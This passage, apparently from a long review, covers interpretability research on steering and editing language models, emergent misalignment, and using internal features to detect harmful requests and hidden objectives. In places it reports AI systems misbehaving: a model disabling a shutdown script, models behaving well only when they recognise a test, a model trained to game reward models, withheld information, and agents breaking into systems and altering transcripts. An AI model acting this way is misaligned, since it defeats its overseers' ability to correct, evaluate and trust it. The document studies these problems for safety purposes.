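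In practice, steering can damage a model's general ability. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite experiments published by O'Brien and colleagues in 2024, in which constantly strengthening a feature for refusing requests could impair unrelated abilities. Later systems try to avoid this by steering only when a separate check finds that a request calls for it. That may limit the harm, but the result then also depends on the quality of the check.

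### New prompts and longer texts

An intervention that works on one prompt may do little on another. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an experiment intended to make Gemma 2 2B better at judging whether film reviews were positive or negative. The intervention raised the model's score by 37 points with one wording of the task and by 3 points with another. The model may already have done well with the second wording, leaving less room to improve. Either way, someone who had tested only the first wording would have greatly overestimated the gain with the second.

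These experiments provide little evidence about whether steering keeps working over long texts. In their main experiment, Arad and colleagues generated at most 20 words or word fragments per text. Steering that is harmless over 20 words could disrupt a long conversation, or the model could gradually return to its usual behaviour.

Better catalogues may improve on these results. An ordinary sparse autoencoder learns the features of each layer separately. In *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) trained the features of each layer to predict those of the next, so an engineer can follow a feature through the network. They compared this method with seven others on eight models, using two tasks: changing the sentiment of a text and choosing truthful answers.

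Stronger steering increases both intended and unintended changes, so one method can look better than another simply because it was applied more strongly. Comparisons often fail to control for this, but Kaneko and colleagues adjusted the strengths until every method changed the model's predictions by the same total amount, then measured how much of that change was intended. Their features did best in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and task, and the lead over every competitor was statistically significant in 12.

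The gains were moderate. In GPT-2 small, steering changed the probability that a text was positive by an average of 17 percentage points with the new features and 12 with an ordinary sparse autoencoder. Kaneko and colleagues needed labelled examples, such as positive and negative sentences, to choose which features to steer. Their main comparison includes only methods based on sparse features, so it doesn't show whether the new features would work better than a difference of means or a prompt. They did not test long texts or prompts written to defeat the steering.

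### Whether the engineer needed the catalogue

When researchers have compared catalogued features with simpler methods, the simpler methods have usually done as well or better. The AxBench results are one example. In another, Lamsiyah and colleagues report a test of steering Llama 3.1 8B to answer in a chosen language. A difference of means scored 84.5 when computed from the model's original activity and 42.3 when computed from sparse features. The two methods used different layers, which may explain part of the gap.

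The filtered features of Arad and colleagues are the best evidence for steering with catalogued features. They scored well above the published results for the difference of means without using any labelled examples, though on fewer concepts. An engineer who has a catalogue but no examples of the behaviour could reasonably start with these features. Writing an instruction is another option, and it scored about twice as high without requiring a catalogue or examples.

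Jørgensen and Hansen note that comparing steering with prompting may be unfair, because companies train these models to follow instructions. That doesn't matter to someone who only wants a better answer. But AxBench tests whether a model mentions something, which a cooperative model can do when told to. Many safety problems involve behaviour that continues despite instructions, such as a model hiding its mistakes after its developers have told it to report them. Prompting has already failed in those cases, and steering with a feature might work better. AxBench can't show whether it does, because none of its tasks requires a model to stop doing something it has been told not to do.

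## Repairing a model by changing a located mechanism

Steering works only while someone applies it. To correct a model permanently, engineers have to change its weights, the stored numbers that determine its behaviour. The obvious approach is to find the part that produces the unwanted behaviour and change it. Researchers have tested this approach most closely on single facts, which should be the easiest case because a fact is narrow and a correction is easy to check.

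### Finding and editing a fact

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) investigated where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, stores facts such as the Space Needle being in Seattle. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times.

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers record all of its internal activity.
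2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the words "Space Needle", and the model usually loses the answer.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back one piece of activity from the clean run. If "Seattle" returns, that piece carried information about the fact.

Suppose the probability of "Seattle" is 0.92 in the clean run, close to 0 in the corrupted run and 0.60 in the restored run. Restoring that piece has then recovered about 65% (0.60 ÷ 0.92) of the probability lost to the noise.

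Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the activity only in layer 15, at the end of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Much of the effect came from the middle layers' feed-forward modules, which process each word separately.

Meng and colleagues then tried to rewrite facts there with a method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). ROME treats W, one grid of weights in a feed-forward module, as a lookup table. The input (the key) is a pattern of activity that represents the subject, and the output (the value) is a pattern that represents information the model has stored about the subject. Editing the model to place the Space Needle in Paris takes three steps.

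1. Find the key, k\*, by averaging the module's activity at the end of "Space Needle" over a set of short random openings.
2. Find a value, v\*, that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the module's normal output, while changing as little as possible of what the model otherwise says about the Space Needle.
3. Change W so that k\* now produces v\*:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

C records how keys vary in ordinary text, and Λ is proportional to the gap between the new value and the old one, v\* − Wk\*. The formula gives the change to W that disturbs the other stored values least. A toy version that leaves out C and has two numbers per key shows that some disturbance remains.

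| Subject | Key | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space Needle | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (0, 5) |
| Something unrelated | (0, 1) | (0, 3) | (0, 3) |
| A similar tower | (0.6, 0.8) | (1.2, 2.4) | (0, 5.4) |

The unrelated subject keeps its value, but the similar tower receives 60% of the change because its key overlaps with the edited one.

In a test on 10,000 facts, ROME produced the new answer 99.8% of the time. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer, meaning further training on the new fact, scored 99.6% on the same measure, so ROME's score alone is not strong support for the plan of locating a mechanism and editing it. ROME's main advantage was that its edits also carried over to rewordings of the fact without changing answers about other subjects.

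### Where a fact is and where to change it

Causal tracing had pointed to the early and middle layers on average, and ROME edited the same one of those layers for every fact. But Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) noted in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that individual facts differ. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, tracing placed many facts outside the layers that editing methods normally change. If location matters, edits should work better on the facts that tracing places in the edited layer.

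They took 652 facts that GPT-J knew. For each one, they measured how strongly tracing pointed to each of several layers, edited the fact at each of those layers, and scored the result:

rewrite score = (probability of new answer after − probability before) ÷ (1 − probability before)

At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, the correlation between tracing and the score was −0.13, so edits did slightly worse when tracing located the fact there. In most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The edited layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in scores, and adding the tracing result raised that to 94.8%.

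Those last two figures exaggerate the contrast somewhat. ROME scored above 96% at every tested layer except the final one, so there was very little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. There, the layer alone explained much less of the variation, 58.5% on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most on an artificial task that copied the set-up of causal tracing, including its noise. Even on that task, an engineer would have got better results by ignoring tracing and picking an early or middle layer.

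Localisation has a reasonable defence, part of which Hase and colleagues make themselves. Tracing did show which type of module to edit and at which word, and ROME works better at the end of the subject's name than elsewhere. Meng and colleagues had also conjectured in 2022 that any middle layer could hold any fact equally well, in which case edits should succeed in many layers. Hase and colleagues suggest that a model builds up its answer over many layers, so an edit in one can override what the others contribute. On this view, tracing correctly finds where a fact is, but the best place to change it may be elsewhere. Similarly, the fault in type 1 diabetes lies in the pancreas, but patients inject insulin under the skin.

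Researchers who edit models have mostly stopped tracing individual facts. *CounterMoral* (2026), which tests edits to a model's moral judgements, applies ROME at the default layer in a standard software package, without any tracing. For GPT-J, that default came from averaged tracing results, so localisation still informed the choice of layer, but once for the whole model rather than for each edit.

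### Whether the edit holds up

If an edit has taught a model that the Space Needle is in Paris, the model should also place it in France and stop recommending it to visitors to Seattle. Zhong and colleagues tested such consequences in 2023 with questions that combine an edited fact with another fact. The edited models recalled the new facts well but did badly on questions about their consequences.

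In *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025), Yang and colleagues reported that editing methods succeeded 38.5% of the time under realistic conditions, compared with 96.8% in earlier reports. The earlier rates were higher mainly because, as the model answered, the tests kept feeding it the correct answer up to that point. Hase and colleagues' scores are based on the probability of a given answer, so they are also weak evidence of what an edited model would write on its own. This doesn't undermine their comparison between layers, but the 99% score doesn't mean a 99% chance of a good answer.

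Yang and colleagues also made many edits in a row, as a company correcting a model over months would have to. The methods broke down within 1,000 edits. One reason may be that, as in the toy table, each edit slightly changes the results for subjects with overlapping keys, and these changes add up. AlphaEdit, another method from 2025, limits each edit to directions that don't affect a sample of stored knowledge, which lets a model take more edits before it degrades.

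Fact editing looks weaker on the second and third tests for a useful list than it did in 2022. An edit has a clear target and a predictable immediate effect, but it does not spread to the facts that depend on the edited one, and it degrades as more edits follow.

### Parts that make up for a missing part

Switching a part off can also do less than its role would suggest, because of self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this in attention heads, the small units that move information between words. Suppose one head directly adds 0.5 to the model's score for the correct next word. The researchers replace the head's output with its output on an unrelated text, which removes the contribution, and the score drops by only 0.2. Later parts of the network have made up the other 0.3:

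self-repair = −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3

Some of this self-repair happens because the network rescales its activity to a standard size before computing the final scores. Removing a head usually makes the total activity smaller, so the rescaling enlarges everything that is left. Suppose the correct word has a score of 15, of which the head contributes 0.5. If the rest grows by 2% when the head is removed, the new score is 14.5 × 1.02 = 14.79, a drop of 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling accounts for perhaps 30% of self-repair. Some also comes from neurons that normally cancel part of the output of earlier components, and that cancel less once the head is gone.

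*The Hydra Effect* (2023) had described the same compensation when whole attention layers were disabled. It occurred even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so might have taught it to compensate.

Self-repair resembles adaptive resistance in tumours, but a tumour evolves under treatment, whereas a trained network's weights stay fixed and it cannot develop new backups without further training. An engineer who finds the existing backup can therefore switch it off too and expect it to stay off.

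It may be hard to find, though, because self-repair was incomplete on average and varied greatly from one word to the next. Sometimes it overcompensated, and the model did better without the head. An engineer who tests a repair on only a few prompts could conclude that a part is unimportant when another part was compensating for it.

### Broad misbehaviour and a few persona features

The most encouraging case for repair concerns a model's general behavior rather than a single fact. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code made it give malicious answers in conversations unrelated to code, which they called emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning on bad advice can have the same effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), a model trained on wrong advice about car maintenance was asked for ways to make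 money quickly, and its suggestions included robbing a bank.

Wang and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, looked for the cause by comparing the model before and after the bad training. They had a catalogue of 2.1 million features for GPT-4o and narrowed it down in steps:

1. They ran both versions on 44 questions and kept about 1,000 features whose activity had risen most.
2. They steered the healthy model with each of these and noted which made it misbehave.
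3. They steered the misaligned models the other way and checked that they behaved better.
4. Only then did they read the texts that activate the remaining features, to work out what the features stood for.

Ten features were left. The strongest responds to speech by morally questionable characters, and the researchers named it the toxic persona. Several others relate to sarcasm. The researchers' explanation is that the model had learned to imitate morally questionable characters from its original training text, and that those characters would give bad advice. Strengthening the character is therefore an easy way for the model to fit the new examples, but it also strengthens the character's other traits.

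This is a better use of a catalogue than most of the steering experiments. Wang and colleagues picked features by measured effect before labelling them, and say they made progress faster than with simpler methods. The result held up when Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in four openly available models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Steering single features returned misaligned models to nearly normal misalignment rates and raised the rates in healthy models to up to 62%.

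However, Wang and colleagues repaired the misaligned model without using the features, by fine-tuning it on secure code. About 120 examples reduced misalignment to 0.1%, and the same amount of training on correct health advice, an unrelated subject, reduced it to 0.5%. Anyone could have tried this without examining the model's internals. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) compared fine-tuning with steering and found that harmless fine-tuning reduced misalignment most, while steering reduced it moderately.

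The features were useful for diagnosis, and possibly for early warning. When only 5% of the training examples were bad, the toxic persona feature was already more active, although the model scored 0% for misalignment on the test. Misalignment appeared on the test only when the share of bad examples reached somewhere between 25% and 75%. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks, and that model also scored 0% for misalignment.

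#### How complete the cure was

Retraining looks less thorough in a later study. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) took GPT-4o models that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and fine-tuned them on 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations, far more than the 120 examples above. The models then appeared aligned on the standard questions. But when prompted to format their answers as Python code, which resembled the insecure code in their training, they gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, about ten times the rate without that prompt. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers.

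Little of the problem remained. Mixing good and bad examples from the start was much worse. With 20% insecure code in the mixture, GPT-4o's rate stayed below 0.4% on the ordinary questions but reached 22.3% with the Python prompt. A developer who ran only the ordinary questions would have passed both models.

Knowing the mechanism might help with the cure here. If the toxic persona feature becomes active on the Python prompts, engineers could use it to look for leftover triggers and train against them. The experiment would be easy for anyone with access to the model and the catalogue. It could fail, though, because the persona explanation may be incomplete. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) argues that bad fine-tuning both shifts a model towards a darker character and damages its ability to keep different characters apart. A feature for one character would be a poor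 guide to that damage.

Vetter and colleagues traced the harmful features to web documents about villains and domination, as the explanation predicts. But fine-tuning a model on those documents did not reliably make it misaligned, while fine-tuning on questions and answers written from the same content did. Removing documents about villains from the training data may therefore not prevent the problem.

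### Preventing a trait while the model trains

With Anthropic's persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues published in 2025, knowledge of the mechanism is part of the treatment itself. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on training language models, explains how to make one. The method starts from a description of a trait, such as flattery, and collects answers that show the trait and answers that don't. The vector is the difference between the model's mean activations on the two sets, so making it doesn't require a catalogue of mechanisms.

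Engineers can steer a finished model by subtracting the vector while the model runs. They can also *add* the vector during fine-tuning. Training changes the weights in ways that help the model fit the examples. If the examples are full of flattery and the vector already supplies it, changing the weights to produce flattery improves the fit less, so training should change them less in that direction. The engineers remove the vector after training, which should leave the model without the trait.

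Chen and Arditi recommended this preventative steering partly because it left general knowledge intact. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested it for other effects in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*. They fine-tuned three models on examples of sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user) and, separately, of hallucination (inventing facts). Without steering, the models scored between 89% and 100% for the trait they were trained on. The table gives the scores with the strongest steering they tried, and the share of harmful requests on one benchmark that succeeded against the hallucination-trained models.

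| Model | Sycophancy, steered | Hallucination, steered | Harmful requests that succeeded, without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.9% | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.8% | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 76.4% | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |

The treatment was partial at best. Only Llama's sycophancy fell by more than half, and its hallucination barely changed. The hallucination vector affected refusals, which it wasn't meant to change, far more than it affected hallucination. This side effect was good, because training on invented facts seems to have made the models more willing to help with harmful requests, and the steering largely undid that.

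The sycophancy vector had worse effects on safety. In Llama, the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 8.2% to 11.9% on one benchmark, while unsafe answers fell slightly on another. In the larger Qwen model, unsafe answers on that second benchmark rose from 42% to 59%. Scores for general knowledge hardly changed in any of these cases, so a developer who checked only those scores would have missed the changes in safety. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the smaller shifts may be noise.

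Other interventions during training have had better and worse results. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) describes an earlier method, concept-ablation fine-tuning, that removes chosen directions from the model's activity while it trains on insecure code. The method cut emergent misalignment about tenfold in one model and sixfold in another. The directions behind the tenfold result came from a standard statistical summary of the activity rather than from a sparse autoencoder. But in an experiment with bad medical advice, steering a model *away* from the misaligned persona during training made the misalignment spread further. That fits the reasoning behind preventative steering, since a model pushed away from the persona has to change its weights more to fit the examples.

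In these cases the direction was part of the treatment, so where the treatment worked, it counts as a success for knowledge of a mechanism. The cases are weaker evidence for catalogues, because the direction came from a description of the trait or a statistical summary. A rival method, inoculation prompting, requires no knowledge of the model's internals. Developers add an instruction to the bad training examples that makes the behaviour seem expected, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant", and leave it out afterwards. Dubiński and colleagues found that this too removes misalignment on ordinary questions, but that some harmless instructions, such as one asking the model to be "maximally truth-seeking", bring it back. Tang and colleagues did not look for such triggers after preventative steering, so it is unclear which method leaves fewer.

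### Repairs that start from catalogue entries

Some researchers use the catalogue to make a lasting change to a model. *CRISP* (2025) is a method for making a model forget a subject, such as dangerous knowledge. It selects features that are more active on texts about that subject than on texts the model should still handle well, then trains the model to keep those features less active when it reads about the subject. The training changes the model's weights, so the effect remains after the autoencoder is removed. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that suppressing the features only while the model runs has given mixed results when the aim was to remove several subjects. They add that such methods can't be ranked fairly until they are tested on the same knowledge and against the same attempts to teach it back.

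LatDefuse, from 2026, repairs wrong answers caused by a distracting document in the model's input. It adjusts catalogue entries at the point where the wrong answer first differs from the correct one. The method requires the correct word at that point, and someone who has that word can usually correct the answer directly. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore treat LatDefuse as evidence that a repair exists in the catalogue, rather than as a way to find one.

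Changing the features that an autoencoder finds may not change a model's behavior. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a grammar test in which researchers copied the values of five features from one sentence into another to make the model prefer a different verb form. This never worked with standard autoencoders, in 512 sentences for GPT-2 or 264 for a small Pythia model. The paper attributes the failures to a few extremely large values in the network's activity that distort what the autoencoder learns. Correcting for them raised the success rate in GPT-2 to between 7% and 9%.

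### Letting another model find the fault

In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra, a leading OpenAI model, access to the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B and asked it to make the small model better at mathematics without any training. Qwen was known to get stuck in loops of reasoning and never finish its answers. Without using a catalogue of mechanisms, Astra traced the loops to a problem in the weights and changed 0.016% of them. Qwen's score on a set of 500 mathematics problems rose from 7.9% to 48.1%, and it became about three times as good at following instructions.

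Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*, repeated the mathematics repair three times from scratch.

| Search | Weights changed | Gain on new problems |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1,023 | 29.45 points |
| Second | 1,037,572 | 5.00 points |
| Third | 1,981,083 | 27.30 points |

All three searches ended in the same weight matrix, in the feed-forward module of layer 23, which is some evidence that the mechanism has a location. But they made very different changes there, and the smallest worked best. The first edit also helped with another task, raising scores on a set of science problems from 1.38% to 21.48%, but the score on a test of scientific programming stayed at zero.

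The method helped much less when the model already worked well. Qwen3.5-9B already solved 97.7% of the mathematics problems, and Astra's best candidate made it slightly worse. Astra ran 16 searches covering seven kinds of task and kept the original weights in six of them because it could not confirm an improvement. These results roughly fit the idea that a small edit can remove a specific fault but cannot easily add ability. Imatinib likewise does little for leukaemias that don't depend on BCR-ABL.

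It is harder to judge how much Astra understood. It could test the small model's responses 50 times, so it might have found a good edit by trying many changes and keeping the best. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) raises this objection, after finding that a model that couldn't run the network or any code relied on local arithmetic and prior expectations instead of following the computation through the weights. In *Weight-Space Programming*, Maier (2026) warns that the original eight experiments are not equally strong, and that some rest on three or four correct answers to toy problems. The mathematics result is among the better supported, because Hu and colleagues reproduced a large gain in two of three attempts. However, they compared the edited model only with the original, so ordinary fine-tuning might have fixed the loops just as well.

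*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested several leading models on 42 tasks that involved reading, repairing and writing weights. The models could read small networks and write working ones to control simple systems. They could not yet reliably patch language models, and they could not tell a difficult repair from an impossible one.

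## How AI laboratories use these catalogues in practice

Most of the uses AI laboratories have published for features and circuits are closer to diagnosis than repair. Researchers use them to detect harmful requests, to work out why a model misbehaved, and to check whether a safety test measured what it was meant to measure. A feature can help with these tasks even if changing it would do no good, as long as it reliably accompanies what the researchers are looking for.

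### Google DeepMind's test of harmful requests

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether sparse autoencoders helped with the practical task of recognising when a user wants help with something harmful. They compared the catalogue's features with a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the model's internal activity by a learned weight and adds up the results.

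The team expected the probe to do well on prompts like those it was trained on. They expected a detector built from the catalogue to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a detector limited to a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training examples.

They trained the detectors on 4,046 prompts to Gemma 2 9B. Some harmful prompts included a jailbreak, which is text designed to get past the model's refusals. Some harmless prompts, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question, looked harmful. They then tested the detectors on 1,014 similar prompts and on 3,850 "shifted" prompts, which came from other collections and used other jailbreaks and disguises.

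The score is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

| Detector | Similar prompts | Shifted prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| One feature | Much worse; could not fit even the training prompts | Below the probe, though sometimes close |
| About 20 features | Nearly perfect | Clearly worse than the probe |
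| Linear probe on the autoencoder's approximation of the activity | About 0.002 below the probe | 0.04 to 0.05 below the probe |

The features did worst where the team had expected them to have an advantage. Training the autoencoders further on conversations helped, but closed only about half the gap. The last row suggests that the gap exists partly because the autoencoder discards some information about harmful intent. But Smith and colleagues could not rule out other explanations. For example, "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts in the model, in which case even a perfect catalogue would need many entries to describe it.

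The catalogue did help the team find a fault in its own data. A feature that responded to question marks was among the best at separating the two kinds of prompt, because only the harmless collection contained questions. The team removed such clues before the main comparison. This also helped the probe, so the comparison is slightly unfair to the features. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found such accidental patterns about as well with simpler methods.

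Smith and colleagues mention a study by Bricken and colleagues in which catalogued features did have a slight advantage in detecting misuse of biology. This was apparently because the method took each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt. Doing the same made little difference to the harmful-intent results.

The team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. They say this test alone would not have justified the decision, but other groups had reported poor results for steering models, in AxBench, and for making them forget dangerous knowledge. They reasoned that if the catalogues were a major advance, it should be easier to find useful tasks on which they beat simpler methods. They kept the autoencoders for exploring strange behaviour and recommended linear probes for monitoring models, which takes little compute.

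### The pragmatic programme and its critics

By December 2025 the change had spread to the team's whole programme. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) wrote that they had given up complete reverse-engineering as their main goal. The autoencoders' approximation errors showed no sign of going away, self-repair made experiments hard to interpret, and models had begun to act over many steps with outside tools, which made their computations even harder to follow.

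In the new programme, researchers start from a safety problem that will matter for future models, and look for a task on today's models that would show progress on it. They then try the simplest methods first, including ones that don't use the model's internals. Much of the team's work in 2024 aimed to make autoencoders reconstruct activity more accurately with fewer features. The team now thinks it learned little from that work, because nobody knew how accurate a catalogue must be to be useful.

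Their own example of a simple method involves Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sometimes disabled a shutdown script when it learned that it would be shut down before it had finished solving mathematics problems. The team did not need to examine the model's features. They read its written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they added to the prompt that shutdown came first, the model always complied.

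The forum post *the pragmatic interpretability trap* opposes the programme and argues that such comparisons will gradually push out research aimed at understanding. Interpretability methods take a lot of resources, and the programme judges them against methods that take few and don't try to explain anything. The projects that survive will be those that scored well, whether or not they taught anyone how the model works.

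The risk seems real, but the team allows for tasks that test understanding, such as predicting which small change to a prompt will stop a behaviour. They also accept that a researcher can score well on a task without making progress on the real problem. For example, a lie detector that only detects when a model writes "I should lie now" would do well on a poor test but miss a model that lies without writing this.

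Researchers also disagree about when to choose a measurable task. According to Nanda and colleagues, Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic prefers to explore a puzzling behaviour freely and uses such tasks mainly to check the result. The pragmatic post opens with an example from that team, so the example's success is better evidence for pragmatic uses of interpretability than for setting a target at the start. Nanda and colleagues reply that Lindsey's team can explore without a target because it is often the first to examine a new model.

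### Looking for a planted objective

If catalogues are best at finding what nobody thought to look for, the fairest test is an investigation where the researchers don't know the answer. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran one in 2025, giving a language model a hidden objective and asking four teams to find out what was wrong with it.

The objective was to get high scores from reward models, the automated systems whose scores guide a language model's training. Marks and colleagues first trained the model on invented documents about reward models' supposed weaknesses, such as giving recipes higher scores when they include chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these weaknesses. It also exploited others that it had encountered only in the documents, which suggested a general aim and not just a set of habits. Lindsey and colleagues used the same approach for the chocolate-recommending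 model whose circuits they traced.

Three teams could examine the model's internals and its training data, and all three found the objective. They combined features from a sparse autoencoder with searches of the training data and attempts to provoke odd behaviour. The fourth team, which could only prompt the model and read its answers, did not find the objective.

The fourth team lacked both the catalogue and the training data, so the catalogue may not explain the difference in results. The invented documents in the data described the weaknesses that the model exploited, so a good search of the data could reveal most of the answer. The exercise shows that features can provide useful leads. To measure how much the features add, Marks and colleagues would have needed teams with the data but no catalogue, and teams with the catalogue but no data, preferably several of each.

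Researchers have since automated such investigations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents a tool that describes a model's activity in words. Agents with the tool did better than agents without it at working out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed without seeing its training data. This is stronger evidence than the 2025 exercise that looking inside models helps, but the tool doesn't use a catalogue of features.

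### Internal evidence in safety assessments

A system card is a company's published report on a new model's abilities and risks. The most influential use of evidence from inside the model in a system card was for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025.

On Anthropic's existing tests, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour suddenly fell to 0%. But the model had also become much better at recognising tests, so it might have behaved well only because it recognised that it was being tested. The system card reports that features for fake or suspicious content had grown more active on such tests during training, which supported this explanation.

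Lindsey's team then used a single pair of contrasting prompts to compute a direction for "this is a test" and subtracted it from the model's activity. Misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%, according to Nanda and colleagues. Features from a sparse autoencoder did not work better than this direction.

The 8% showed that Anthropic couldn't take the 0% at face value, but it doesn't measure how the model would behave in real use. Steering can cause bad behaviour as a side effect, and several other directions stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it misbehave more. The interpretability work changed the assessment of the model but didn't repair it.

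The evidence about Claude Opus 4.5, released two months later, is harder to interpret. In one test, the model found a false news story damaging to Anthropic and left it out of its answer to the user while features related to concealment were active. This supports the view that the model knew it was withholding something, but it doesn't settle whether the model meant to mislead the user or was avoiding a story it had reason to distrust.

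Even where features are informative, finding the right ones takes a lot of work. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes the usual procedure. Researchers find a conversation in which the model did something worrying, look for important features that were active, and use those to search other conversations or to trace the model's steps. But an autoencoder lists the active features separately for every word or word fragment. If 50 features are active on each fragment, a 1,000-fragment answer produces 50,000 entries to sort through, many of them about grammar or particular words.

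One proposed remedy is to average the model's activity over a whole answer before looking for features, which would reduce the 50,000 entries to 50. In one example, a model wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. The ordinary features were mostly about digits and arithmetic, while the strongest averaged feature was about wrong answers to number puzzles. An AI judge preferred the averaged features as a complete description of an answer 77% of the time. They were worse for picking out one answer from ten (74% correct, compared with 95% for ordinary features), because averaging loses specific phrases.

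### From features to sentences

Anthropic's researchers increasingly use tools that don't rely on a catalogue. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave their agents one such tool, a natural language autoencoder. It has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study.

1. The first part receives the model's internal activity at one point and writes a description of it.
2. The second part receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the original activity.
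3. Training rewards the pair for an accurate reconstruction.

Leaving something important out of the description should make the reconstruction worse, so training should favour including it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* explains that the method is appealing because anyone can read a sentence, while features and circuit diagrams still need trained researchers to interpret them. For example, according to the tool's output, Claude Opus 4.6 plans its rhymes in advance, as Lindsey and colleagues had found in an older model using features.

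Before Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, researchers used the tool to look for cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't mention it. They found some, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed their main cases with other methods.

The descriptions need confirmation because training rewards accurate reconstruction, not truth. Dubach notes in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* that they can contain false claims and vary with the layer of the network. Researchers have changed a model's output by editing a description and feeding the result back, so some descriptions do capture a cause. But it is hard to trace a sentence in a description to the part of the activity that produced it, whereas a catalogue entry corresponds to a fixed direction that anyone can test again.

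In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey announced that his team had moved over the past year from mainly seeking a full understanding of the mechanisms inside neural networks towards work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. He reported that a full understanding had proved difficult, while work on translating the networks' activity into text was progressing well.

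His other reasons concern the models more than the methods. Models have attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, and investigators need to know why. Reading a model's written reasoning may also become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model.

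Anthropic is starting to use the new tools as the basis for monitoring models in use, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) similarly describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) found no mention of interpretability in the 142 pages of reports on the incident by OpenAI and the evaluation group METR. The investigators relied mostly on what the agents had written, although the agents had altered about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated. METR could not run the main model involved. Interpretability tools might have helped, but the case provides no evidence either way.

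### Markers and treatments

Doctors use many measurements in this way. Damaged heart muscle releases the protein troponin into the blood, so a high level helps doctors diagnose a heart attack, but they don't treat it by removing troponin. A biomarker only has to correlate reliably with the illness and, unlike a treatment target, doesn't have to cause it.

Features and probes meet this weaker requirement more easily. The security-risk features in Claude Mythos were a good marker of aggressive behaviour, but suppressing them made the behaviour worse. Similarly, extra heartbeats after a heart attack marked a higher risk of death, but the drugs used to suppress them in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial increased deaths.

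A marker can still lead to a treatment without being one itself. A HER2 test, for example, identifies the breast cancer patients who should receive trastuzumab. Likewise, if a feature reveals a problem early, a company could use it to decide when to retrain a model or correct its data, even if nobody steers the model with that feature.

A marker that is accurate in a study may not be useful in practice, especially when the problem it detects is rare. Suppose 1,000 out of a million requests are harmful. A detector that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the others would find 950 harmful requests and raise 9,990 false alarms, so fewer than one in ten flagged requests would be harmful. Medical screening has the same difficulty, and doctors usually handle it by giving a second, more expensive test to anyone whose first result is positive.

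Another weakness of markers inside a network is that training can change them to look the way developers want, which doesn't happen with a medical marker such as troponin. Dubach worries that if a company rewarded a model for having harmless-looking descriptions, the model could learn to produce them without changing its behavior. Laboratories would therefore benefit from keeping some markers out of training.

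### The case for continuing to seek full explanations

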